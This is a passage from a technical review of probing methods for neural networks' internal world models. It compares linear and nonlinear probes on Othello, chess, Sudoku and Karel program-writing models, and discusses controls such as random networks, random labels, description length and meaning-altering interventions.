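This is very close to Li and colleagues' results for the random network, where linear probes had errors of 26.7% to 28.9% and nonlinear probes 25.4% to 26.4%. Even a random network can carry information about which squares are occupied. Its attention heads mix the vectors of earlier moves into the vector at the current position. Because that vector has 512 numbers to hold at most 60 different move vectors, a linear probe can largely detect which ones are present. In the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, before that layer's MLP.

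Linear probes do somewhat better than 26.5% on trained networks:

- Nanda and colleagues measured errors of 25.0% to 25.6% after the first seven layers, using Li and colleagues' network.
- Hazineh and colleagues measured 24.2% to 25.1%.
- Garg's 74.5% accuracy corresponds to an error of 25.5%.
- Li and colleagues' own figures, 20.4% to 23.1%, are the lowest.

The probes must therefore pick up some information about colour. They can do this without the product because the four combinations in the table aren't exactly equally common. The player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one more, so "yours" tends to be more common than "mine", and the turn alone partly predicts each disc's colour.

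Garg tested how accurate a classifier can be with only such hints by training classifiers on a summary of the moves instead of a network's activations. For each square, the summary recorded whether a player had placed a disc there, whether that player was the one about to move, and how long ago the disc was placed, but it ignored all flips. The best classifier got 64% of the occupied squares and 80% of all squares right, which is better than Garg's linear probe and about as good as Li and colleagues' best linear probe. A linear probe's score with absolute labels is therefore not evidence that the network computes any flips.

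These classifiers reproduce a small version of the gap. With absolute labels, a linear classifier scored 76% and the best nonlinear one 80%. With relative labels, which match the summary's description of the players, the scores were 80% and 81%. No network was involved, so the larger gap under absolute labels here can't come from how a network represents the board.

The disc count also resolves an inconsistency in Li and colleagues' paper, where a footnote gives the error rate for always answering "empty" as 47% rather than 52.95%. About 53% of squares are occupied, so 47% must be the accuracy. Garg's figure of 46% accuracy for the most common label is consistent with this.

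The match with 26.5% doesn't prove this explanation, because a probe that mistook some occupied squares for empty ones but got more of the colours right could have the same overall error. A stronger test would report errors separately for empty and occupied squares. If the explanation is right, nearly all of the linear probe's mistakes should be black discs classified as white, or the reverse.

### What the labels do to onset times

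With absolute labels, linear probes never reach the 90% accuracy criterion in these networks, so they have no onset time. The finished network already stores both a and b linearly, but a linear probe could read the absolute colour only if the network also computed their product, which would do little to help it predict legal moves. A researcher who saw only the two absolute-label curves might wrongly conclude that the network had learned the board in a nonlinear form and had not yet linearized it.

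With a lower criterion, the onset would mean little, because it would depend on small differences in how well each probe guesses colours. Linear probes with absolute labels score 71% to 73% on a random network and 74% to 80% after training, depending on the study. At a criterion of 75%, Hazineh and colleagues' probes would have an onset after some layers and Garg's would have none.

The nonlinear probe's onset with absolute labels is more informative, but the probe can recover the colour only when both the relative board and the turn are readable. Transformers of this type usually add a vector for each position in the sequence, which makes odd and even moves easy to tell apart even before training. Unless turns are forfeited, the nonlinear onset should therefore come when the relative board becomes readable, if the probe has enough data to learn the product of the two. If the network stores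 the relative board linearly from the start, a linear probe with relative labels should have about the same onset.

The same training run could then show an unlimited gap with one kind of label and almost none with the other. To distinguish the possible causes, a study would need four curves, for both probes with both kinds of label:

- If mismatched labels are the only cause, the two relative-label curves should rise together, and only the absolute-label curves should separate.
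- If the network linearizes the board during training, the nonlinear probe should also lead with relative labels at first, and the linear probe should catch up later.
- If the nonlinear probe works out part of the board itself, it should also lead with relative labels, and it should do well on activations from a network that hasn't computed the board.

Garg's table gives the last point on each of the four curves. The two relative-label curves end together, which rules out a lasting gap. They could still have been far apart earlier in training if the network first stored the relative board in a nonlinear form and then made it linear.

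### Chess and Sudoku

Chess pieces, like Othello discs, can be divided into mine and yours. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games. Linear probes then classified each square as blank or as one of the six kinds of piece in either colour, giving 13 classes. The best probes were right on 99.1% of squares for the 8-layer network and 99.6% for the 16-layer network, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights.

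This shows that a linear board representation doesn't depend on training with random games. That was in doubt because, Karvonen notes, linear probes had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the Othello network had too little training data, and used about 120 times as many games.

The chess result is weaker evidence about labels. Karvonen used relative labels, following Nanda and colleagues, and fitted one set of probes to White's moves and another to Black's. Within each set, the same player is always about to move. In White's set, "mine" and "white" therefore refer to the same pieces, and the probes would work equally well if the network stored relative or absolute colours. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to fit one linear probe for each kind of label, each on both players' moves, as in the Othello studies. Karvonen's blog post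 reports that the chess network uses relative colours, but the high accuracy of the separate probes doesn't establish this.

The choice of label affects more in Sudoku than in Othello, where it affects only how a piece's colour is described. A Sudoku player fills a grid of 81 cells with the digits 1 to 9 so that each digit appears once in every row, column and three-by-three box. For *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It correctly completed 97.5% of new puzzles. They then fitted linear probes to the network's activations after it had read all of a puzzle's clues but before it had filled any cells.

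Linear probes for the most obvious label, the digit in each cell, were never more than about 80% accurate. Kniazev and Fijalkow then tried two other kinds of label, partly because changing the labels had worked for Othello. One set of probes predicted which digits could still go in each empty cell, and the other predicted whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box. Both sets were perfectly accurate in the middle layers.

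The three results make sense if the network stores the puzzle by row, column and box. Let r, c and x be 1 if the digit 5 is already present in a cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. An empty cell can take a 5 only if all three are 0, meaning r + c + x is less than 1. A linear probe can check this because it only has to compare a sum with a threshold.

The three facts don't determine whether the cell contains a 5. If the top-left cell holds a 5, then r, c and x are all 1. But they are also all 1 if the top-left cell is empty and there are 5s in the seventh cell of the first row, the sixth cell of the first column and the middle of the top-left box. A linear probe must give the same answer in both cases if these three facts are its only inputs.

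The probes' learned directions support this explanation. For a given digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the probes for whether it could go in each cell, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In layer 6, the similarity was about 0.65 for cells that shared a box and also a row or column, about 0.33 for cells that shared only one of the three, and close to 0 for cells that shared none. You would expect this pattern if the network built each cell's candidates from facts about its row, column and box.

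In Othello, a disc's relative colour and the turn together determine its absolute colour, so a small nonlinear probe can always recover the absolute colour from them. In Sudoku, r, c and x don't determine the cell's contents, so a nonlinear probe would need other information from the activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow used only linear probes, so it isn't known whether a nonlinear one would have done better than 80%.

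In both games, a low linear score shows only that a linear probe can't read the board using the researcher's labels. The probe might succeed with different ones. Othello has an obvious alternative to absolute colour, but in a less familiar domain, a researcher may not know which other labels to try.

### Evidence from training checkpoints

A limited search found no study that fits both kinds of probe across the training checkpoints of an Othello or chess network, with either kind of label, so the four curves described above appear to be unmeasured. Hazineh and colleagues tracked how often their Othello networks made legal moves during training, but fitted their probes only after training. Kniazev and Fijalkow leave for future work the question of when the row, column and box representation emerges.

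In the closest study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked why an Othello network learns the state of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They trained a network and fitted linear probes to its final activations. They then retrained it from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order, so that it went through the same sequence of steps.

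During the second run, they measured how each update to the weights moved the activations towards their final values along the probe's direction. If w is that direction, the remaining distance at step t is:

R = ½ (w · x at step t − w · x at the end)²

Here w · x is the probe's weighted sum of the activations. Rofin and colleagues split each update into three parts. The first came from predicting the next move at the same position in the game. The second came from later positions, which can use the stored information through attention. The third came from the network's use of the same weights at every position, so something it learns for one position can also appear at others where it isn't needed.

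The total push towards the final representation was stronger for squares that affected the next legal moves (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 19.1) than for other squares (4.4 to 10.1). Predicting the next move clearly contributed to the push on the first group, but its effect on the second was indistinguishable from zero. The second group still received a push from later positions and from the shared weights.

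These results suggest that some squares may become readable sooner than others, depending on how often they matter for the next move. Measuring onset by average accuracy over the whole board could hide these differences. But the study doesn't measure onsets, and a strong total push can build up early or late in training.

Rofin and colleagues' measure also can't detect linearization, because it uses a fixed direction w taken from the finished network. If the network had first stored the board nonlinearly or along other directions, the measure would show only that the activations were still far from their final values. Detecting such a stage would require fitting new linear and nonlinear probes at each checkpoint.

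## Could the nonlinear probe be computing the state itself?

A nonlinear probe could be computing part of the board state itself. A small MLP can't replay a long Othello game from a list of moves, but it can carry out a last step that the network hasn't learned yet. The nonlinear onset would then come when the network had most of what it needed to work out the board, and the gap before the linear onset would last until the network learned that step. Researchers have several controls for this problem, but most are better at detecting a probe that memorizes its answers than one that computes them.

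### How much a small probe can compute

Li and colleagues point out that the board is generally a nonlinear function of the moves. Either the network or the probe therefore has to calculate the flips. A probe with unlimited capacity could calculate them all, but real probes are much weaker. A rough count, which does not come from any of the papers, shows what a probe with 128 hidden units could do.

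Suppose a checkpoint holds the latest move and the board as it stood before that move, both in a form that a linear probe can read. To update square D4, the probe has to recognize every situation in which the new disc flips it. In each one, the new disc lies on one side of D4, another disc of the same colour lies on the other side, and opposing discs fill all the squares between them. If k conditions must hold, and each counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, a single hidden unit can check them all:

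ReLU(sum of the conditions − (k − 1))

The result is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. D4 has three squares to its left and four to its right. That gives 12 pairs of positions for the two enclosing discs, and either disc could be the new one, so the row has 24 situations. The column and the long diagonal also have 24 each, and the other diagonal has 18. The total is 90, the most for any square. A probe with 128 hidden units could therefore use up to 90 to apply the latest move to any square, leaving at least 38 to carry over the square's previous state.

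The probe couldn't replay a whole game this way, because the flips at each move depend on the board left by the move before. Replaying 30 moves therefore takes 30 rounds of the calculation, and one hidden layer provides only one. Without the earlier boards, the probe would need units for an enormous number of move histories.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish an unfinished calculation from a finished board stored in a nonlinear form, because in both cases one more nonlinear step turns the activations into the board. It is more useful to ask whether the network had to learn anything about flips to produce those activations. Researchers can try to answer this with a control, estimating how accurate the same probe would be if the network had learned nothing about flips.

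### Untrained networks

In the random-network control for Othello, the probe labels about three-quarters of the squares correctly, so it can reach that accuracy from the input and the network's architecture alone.

A linear probe can score perfectly on some properties even when the network is untrained. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and fitted linear probes before and after training. Before training, probes on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet already identified colour perfectly. On pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, probes on the same untrained layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training the network to classify one property made probes more accurate on that property,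 unless they were already perfect, and less accurate on the others.

Hermann and Lampinen also measured how much better a nonlinear probe does than a linear one. They gave a five-layer network strings of 32 bits, with labels that depended on two features. A weighted sum could extract the easy feature. The hard feature was whether two particular bits differed, which is the matching problem again. They fitted linear probes and MLPs with 64 hidden units to the trained network's last hidden layer, using 2,048 examples for each. The MLPs were only slightly better than the linear probes at reading the hard feature. When the easy feature predicted the labels well enough for the network to rely on it, both kinds of probe did much worse on the hard one.

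The MLPs had only a small advantage, even though four hidden units can solve the matching problem from the original bits, because the last layer no longer held those bits cleanly. Linear probes could recover a single bit with only about 80% accuracy when the network wasn't using the feature. If the errors on two such bits were independent, a probe that combined the two recovered bits would be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A nonlinear probe can finish a calculation only if the network has kept the information it needs. This comparison used trained networks, so it concerns a gap in accuracy, not in onset time.

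A random-network control covers only step 0. Training can make the information a probe needs to compute the state easier to use long before the network computes the state itself. An Othello network can avoid many illegal moves just by keeping a clear record of which squares are occupied, and it may learn to separate the two players' moves before it learns to track flips. With absolute labels, Garg's summary of the moves, which ignored all flips, allowed an accuracy about six percentage points higher than nonlinear probes reach on a random network. A probe on a checkpoint that had learned only to keep such a summary could therefore beat the control without the network computing any flips.

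### Probes on the raw input

Another option is to train the probe directly on the input. If this probe does as well as one trained on the activations, the network's contribution is in doubt. Garg's move summary is a control of this kind, and so is the classifier that Reblitz-Richardson trained on the words in each sentence.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this control on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained one linear probe on the model's activations and another on the raw observations to predict task progress, defined as the fraction of a task's time remaining. The training data were 50 recordings of the robot adding a condiment to a dish. On 100 recordings from outside the training distribution, the probe on activations had an R² of 0.807 and the probe on raw observations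 had an R² of −2,627.7.

A probe that always predicted the average would get an R² of 0, so the second probe's predictions were far off, with an average error of 11.97 on a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. This shows that the probe couldn't generalize from 50 recordings of raw observations. It is only weak evidence about whether a nonlinear probe could compute the state itself, because an MLP might perform differently.

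The result of an input-only control also depends on how the researcher encodes the input. A list of move tokens would be harder for an MLP to use than a table giving the player and the time of each move. A network may build something like that table early in training, so a control that uses the plain list can underestimate what the probe could compute from the activations.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing a probe on labels that the network can't have learned. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an older language model, and assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity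 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags could therefore come from its greater ability to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags, but dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably help.

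The results differed on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The MLP scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, but the MLP scored even higher on the control, at 93.0%. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, their best MLP still scored higher than the bilinear probe, at 92.8% to 91.0%. They concluded that the simpler probe probably couldn't extract some of the grammatical information.

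This control works less well as a test of computation. In Othello, the equivalent control would give each of the 60 move tokens a random label. The probe would have to memorize 60 labels but wouldn't have to compute which discs flip, so its score wouldn't measure whether it could work out the board. Pimentel and colleagues make a similar objection about language. The best model for the control task only memorizes, but in real text a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so its label depends on context.

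Random labels also don't guarantee that the probe does all the computation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control depends on the activations not containing the random tags, but activations that identify a word already contain everything needed to look up its tag.

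When data come in sequences, researchers can design the control to account for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from a model's written reasoning to predict which would lead to a correct answer when patched, or copied, into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. An Othello study could likewise shuffle boards among games at the same move number to measure how much of a probe's score comes from detecting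 the move number.

### Hidden units and shuffled labels in a robot model

Bhardwaj and colleagues combined random labels with a test of probe capacity. They used π0.5 fine-tuned on ten manipulation tasks, with 500 recordings of each task. On the first layer of its language component, they trained probes with 0 (a linear probe), 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units. They trained each size once on the true progress labels and once on labels shuffled across all the activations, and kept a fifth of the recordings for testing. The probes did much better with the true labels, even at high capacity, and the researchers concluded that the signal was a meaningful property of the layer.

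The result is good evidence that the layer carries information about progress, but weak evidence about whether the layer or the probe computes it. Hewitt and Liang's random tags stay the same for each word, so a probe can memorize them and apply them to new sentences. Bhardwaj and colleagues' shuffled labels follow no rule, so although a wide probe may memorize them for the training recordings, this doesn't help it with new ones. Progress falls evenly from 1 to 0 in each recording, so the best strategy for the shuffled labels is to answer 0.5 every time, for an average error of about 0.25. The probe with true labels will beat that if the activations contain any clue to progress, even if the probe does most of the computing itself.

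The linear probe's R² of 0.95 on this layer is more informative, because it means a nonlinear probe could explain at most another 5% of the variation.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains its control probe to predict shuffled targets from the true physical state instead of a network's activations. It then uses the same control error for every model in that environment. This gives a common scale for comparing models, but it can't show what a probe could compute from any particular model's activations.

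### Counting the effort of learning

A probe that has to work out the flips should need more training data than one that only reads the board. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the extra bits needed because the probe has to be learned.

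In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given the blocks so far)

An invented example has 1,600 three-way labels, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes about 158 bits to encode. On the other four, one probe's losses are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per label, and another's are 1.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Both probes finish with the same loss, but the total for all five blocks is about 360 bits with the first probe and 870 with the second.

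Voita and Titov repeated the grammatical-tag experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

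On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of experiments, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for a partly randomized one, while the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

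The method should also detect some computation by the probe in Othello, since Garg's nonlinear probe, trained on limited data, did worse with absolute labels than with relative ones. But a code could be long either because the probe is finishing the network's calculation or because it is reading a board state that the network has already computed and stored in a complicated way.

In *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues applied description length to a whole training run. They probed 58 checkpoints from each of five BERT language models and compared each code length with the one at step 0. On two of the nine tasks, probes of the random networks at step 0 already scored above 60% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The score for grammatical tags levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but the code kept getting shorter. An onset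 based on code length could therefore come later than one based on the probe's score. They used only linear probes, so they couldn't compare linear and nonlinear onsets.

### New combinations and changed inputs

A probe that has memorized a table of answers should fail on combinations it hasn't seen. Hermann and Lampinen included such combinations in their validation data. For example, the validation pictures for colour contained shapes that appeared in none of the training pictures. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on some of the ten robot tasks and tested them on the rest. The best single training task gave an R² of about 0.39 on the others, and the best set of eight gave about 0.85. Results varied widely with the choice of tasks, and the average R² stayed near 0.37 with three or more training tasks.

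Testing on new Othello games can detect a probe that memorized its training games, but it can't rule out one that computes the board state itself. A probe that learned the rule for flipping discs would pass, because the rule also applies to new games.

Changing one part of the input can reveal which information a probe uses. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the images the same but changed the object named in the robot's instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate". The robot now made no progress on the instructed task, but the output of the linear probe with an R² of 0.95 hardly changed. The probe probably relied on the images alone, which neither the shuffled labels nor a high score had revealed.

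### Carrying one probe through training

Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint creates another ambiguity, because the probe changes along with the network. If a researcher uses one frozen probe throughout, any rise in its score must come from changes in the network.

A fall in the score is harder to interpret. Suppose the network stores whether a disc is mine or yours as +1 or −1 along one direction, and later training rotates that direction by an angle θ. The frozen probe now picks up cos θ times the original signal, plus anything else the network has put along the old direction. At 45° it picks up 71% of the signal, and at 90° it picks up none, even though a new probe could read the signal perfectly.

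Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured how far their probes' directions rotated from one checkpoint to the next. The angle was about 45° when learning was fastest and 5° to 20° at the end of training. Frozen probes are therefore least reliable during the fastest learning, when an onset is most likely.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that linear probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the activations still contained the information. Dingeto then used pairs of activations for the same inputs, without any labels, to fit an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost.

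Frozen probes sometimes keep working after the model changes. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe fitted at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, though it predicted the model's test performance rather than a world state. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts can also work on a model's successors.

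Dingeto's method suggests a better version of this control for Othello. A researcher could use an affine map to align each checkpoint's activations with those from the checkpoint where the probe was fitted, then apply the frozen nonlinear probe. An affine map can't calculate flips, so it wouldn't add the kind of computation the control is meant to exclude. The frozen probe could still be finishing the calculation itself, but it would do the same calculation at every checkpoint.

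### A separate control for each checkpoint

Another approach avoids board probes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, list spurious correlations among the weaknesses of trained probes. They instead fitted linear maps between the activations of different Othello models and found that the aligned activations were very similar. No probe could have computed the board here, but two models that recorded only the moves might also have similar activations, so the similarity doesn't show that either model computed the board.

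The most direct control would train the probe to predict something as hard to compute from the moves as the real state, but which the network does not need for its own task. In Othello, this could be the board that the same moves would produce if discs flipped only along rows and columns. Jin and Rinard use a related control for programs, changing the meaning of the instructions.

At each checkpoint, a researcher would train one nonlinear probe on the real board and an identical one on the altered board. If both did equally well, the probes could be computing the boards from the moves. The two boards agree on many squares, so if the network had computed the real board, that would also help the probe trained on the altered one. Scoring only the squares where the boards differ would reduce this problem. The table gives invented scores for those squares.

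| Training step | Probe for the real board | Probe for the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 62% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 64% |
| 20,000 | 91% | 65% |

Suppose we define the onset as the first checkpoint where the probe for the real board beats its control by at least 10 percentage points. The onset is step 5,000 if the control is the random network at step 0, but step 10,000 if each checkpoint has its own control, because the probe for the real board and its control had improved equally by step 5,000.

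## What did probing a program-writing model throughout training show?

Jin and Rinard fitted one linear and two nonlinear probes to the same language model at regular points in its training. The nonlinear probes ended with much higher accuracy, but the accuracy of all three began its lasting rise in the same phase of training, so the run shows no clear difference in onset time. A control that changed the meaning of the model's programs removed an early peak that could have been mistaken for an early onset.

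### The robot and its programs

Karel is a beginners' programming language for steering a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used 8 × 8 grids containing obstacles and markers. Their version of the language has five instructions: move one square forward (which does nothing if an obstacle is in the way), turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. It has no loops or conditions, so a program is just a list of instructions.

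The training set consisted of random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Before each program, the text included five pairs of grids, each showing the robot's surroundings before and after the program ran. A transformer with 350 million weights learned to predict the next token of this text. The world state in this study is the grids between the first and last instructions, which the text never showed. After about 76,000 training steps, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

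Every 4,000 training steps, the researchers had the model write programs and recorded its activations at each instruction, averaging them across all layers into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They ran the programs to find the robot's direction, its position, and whether it faced an obstacle at each point. They then trained new probes of three kinds to predict these features from the activations: a linear probe, an MLP with a hidden layer of 256 units, and an MLP that added a second hidden layer of 1,024 units.

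Their score, which they call semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

semantic content = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

For example, accuracies of 50%, 60% and 75% give a semantic content of 60.8%.

In this study, the "current" state is the one after the instruction the model is about to write. To predict it, a probe has to detect both the robot's situation so far and the model's choice of next instruction. Probes for the state one instruction earlier, which depends only on what the model has already written, scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher.

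### Three phases of training

Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases. At first the model "babbles", writing a small number of repetitive programs. It then learns the syntax of the language, and its programs become more varied but mostly fail to do what the grids specify. In the last phase, roughly the second half of training, it learns to write programs that work.

Semantic content was fairly high during babbling. For all three probes, it fell to a minimum while the model learned syntax, then rose in the last phase. The table gives each probe's final score for the current state and the R² measuring how closely that score followed the percentage of correct programs over the second half of training.

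| Probe | Final semantic content | R² with correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 0.904 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 0.886 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 0.821 |

If onset means reaching a score of 75%, both nonlinear probes have an onset and the linear probe has none. But the linear probe's score began its sustained rise in the same phase as theirs, so the fixed threshold exaggerates the difference in time, as in the earlier invented example. The rises could still have started up to 4,000 steps apart, because that was the gap between snapshots.

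The R² values don't show that the linear probe is the best guide to the model's ability. They are too close to rank using only about nine checkpoints from one run. Two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will also correlate strongly, even if neither depends on the other.

### Direction, position and obstacles

An appendix to the paper gives the final accuracy for each feature, separated by the number of instructions the robot has carried out. These are the results after five instructions:

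| Feature | Linear | MLP, one hidden layer | MLP, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 51.5% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| Position | 60.1% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Obstacle ahead | 76.0% | 80.2% | 80.4% |

The nonlinear probes are more accurate on all three features, but most of the gap comes from direction. The combined score doesn't show how the results differ by feature. With a threshold of 75%, all three probes would pass on obstacles, only the nonlinear ones on direction, and none on position.

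Direction may be hard for a linear probe because the robot's final direction depends on both its starting direction and its net turn, meaning its right turns minus its left turns. For example, a robot that starts facing north or south and makes either no net turn or a half-turn ends up facing north only if it starts north and makes no net turn, or starts south and makes a half-turn. This is the matching problem again, so a linear probe couldn't solve it if the model stored the starting direction and the net turn separately. The model would have a reason to do so, because the five grids in an example can have different starting directions but all have the same net turn. Probing for the net turn would test this explanation.

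The appendix has no training curves for the separate features, so it doesn't show whether their probe accuracies rose together. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), tracks accuracy for direction alone during training, using a linear probe and a model trained on shorter programs. Accuracy started at the 25% expected from guessing and rose along with the percentage of correct programs (R² = 0.968). The earlier version had no nonlinear probe for comparison.

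The training text may also affect how linear the information is. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training data never included the result of a shorter one. The linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, while the two-layer MLP's rose only from 87.1% to 87.6%. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model partly recalls results from its training data, and that a simple probe can read recalled results more easily. Accuracy on position shows no such jump and mostly falls as programs get longer, as you would expect if errors build up from one instruction to the next.

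### Changing what the instructions mean

The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, with the probe itself computing where the robot is. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. It is more of a concern here than in Othello because the programs are short and some of the calculations are easy. To find the robot's direction, a probe only has to count the turns, add the starting direction and take the remainder after dividing by four, which a small hidden layer can do. Nonlinear probes have their largest advantage over linear ones on this feature.

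Because random labels can't test this, Jin and Rinard developed a control they call a semantic probing intervention:

1. They kept the model's programs and stored activations unchanged.
2. They reassigned the meanings of the instructions and ran the programs again from the same starting grids, which gave a new set of states.
3. They trained a new probe of the same kind to predict the new states from the old activations.

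If the activations hold only a record of the instructions, the new probe should be able to learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the original ones. If the model has already worked out the original states, the new probe should do worse, because it has to convert those states or start again from whatever record remains. They tried two sets of new meanings:

| Instruction | Meaning under "flip" | Meaning under "adversarial" |
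|---|---|---|
| Turn right | turn left | move |
| Turn left | turn right | turn right |
| Move | move | turn left |
| Put marker | put marker | turn left |
| Pick marker | pick marker | turn right |

Suppose the robot starts facing north and the program is "turn right, move". Under the original meanings, it ends up one square east, facing east. Under "flip", it ends up one square west, facing west. Under "adversarial", it moves one square north and then turns to face west.

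At the end of training, all three probes did worse with the new meanings:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 5.9 | 53.1% | 10.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 2.3 | 66.7% | 12.4 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 1.7 | 76.1% | 6.2 |

Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis because of these drops and because most of them grew as the model wrote more correct programs. The exception was the drop for the two-layer MLP under "adversarial", where the relationship was weak (R² = 0.252) and not statistically significant.

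### A false early onset

The control matters most at the start of training, because the uncorrected scores were high during babbling, when the model could hardly write a working program. A researcher who defined onset as the first time a score reached a moderate threshold could have placed it in this phase, long before the model learned what the instructions do.

The early scores were high because each checkpoint's probes were trained and tested on programs that the model itself had written, and during babbling it wrote only a few different programs. If nearly all of them consisted of repeated right turns, for example, a probe could predict the direction from the starting direction and the number of instructions so far. Neither the probe nor the model would need a general rule for running programs. As the programs became more varied, this shortcut stopped working and the scores fell.

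The shortcut works equally well under "flip", where the repeated right turns become repeated left turns. When Jin and Rinard subtracted the flip score from the original score, the early peak disappeared. The difference was still around zero in the middle phase and became clearly positive only around the last phase. By this corrected measure, the onset for all three probes comes at about the time the model starts to learn what the instructions mean.

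Correcting with the "adversarial" meanings was less useful. During babbling, the difference between the original and adversarial scores was noisy and often negative, probably because some of the repeated programs were easier to follow under the new meanings. A badly matched control can therefore also give the wrong onset time.

Using the model's own programs could also raise scores just because those programs got shorter. By the end of training, they were shorter on average than the programs used to produce the grids, and the robot's position is easier to predict after fewer instructions. However, when Jin and Rinard grouped the corrected scores by the number of instructions carried out, they found the same late rise in each group, so program length doesn't explain the rise.

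### How much the control establishes

The drops are evidence that the activations fit the original meanings better than the altered ones, but their size is a poor measure of how much the model has computed. The flip drop in particular should shrink as the probe gets stronger, even if the model tracks the robot perfectly.

This is because the flipped direction is easy to work out from the original one. The two are the same if the robot ends up facing along the axis it started on, north–south or east–west, and opposite otherwise. A probe that can read the original direction and the starting axis therefore has enough information to recover the flipped direction, but combining the two is another version of the matching problem, which only a nonlinear probe can solve. This fits the smaller drop for the two-layer MLP, 1.7 points compared with 5.9 for the linear probe. A small drop could mean either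 that the probe ran the program itself or that it converted a state the model had already computed.

The "adversarial" meanings are harder to convert, but also harder to follow from scratch. In the original language, the probe can ignore the two marker instructions because they don't affect any of the three probed features, whereas all five instructions matter under "adversarial". Jin and Rinard raise this objection in their follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), and accept that the extra difficulty could account for the drop.

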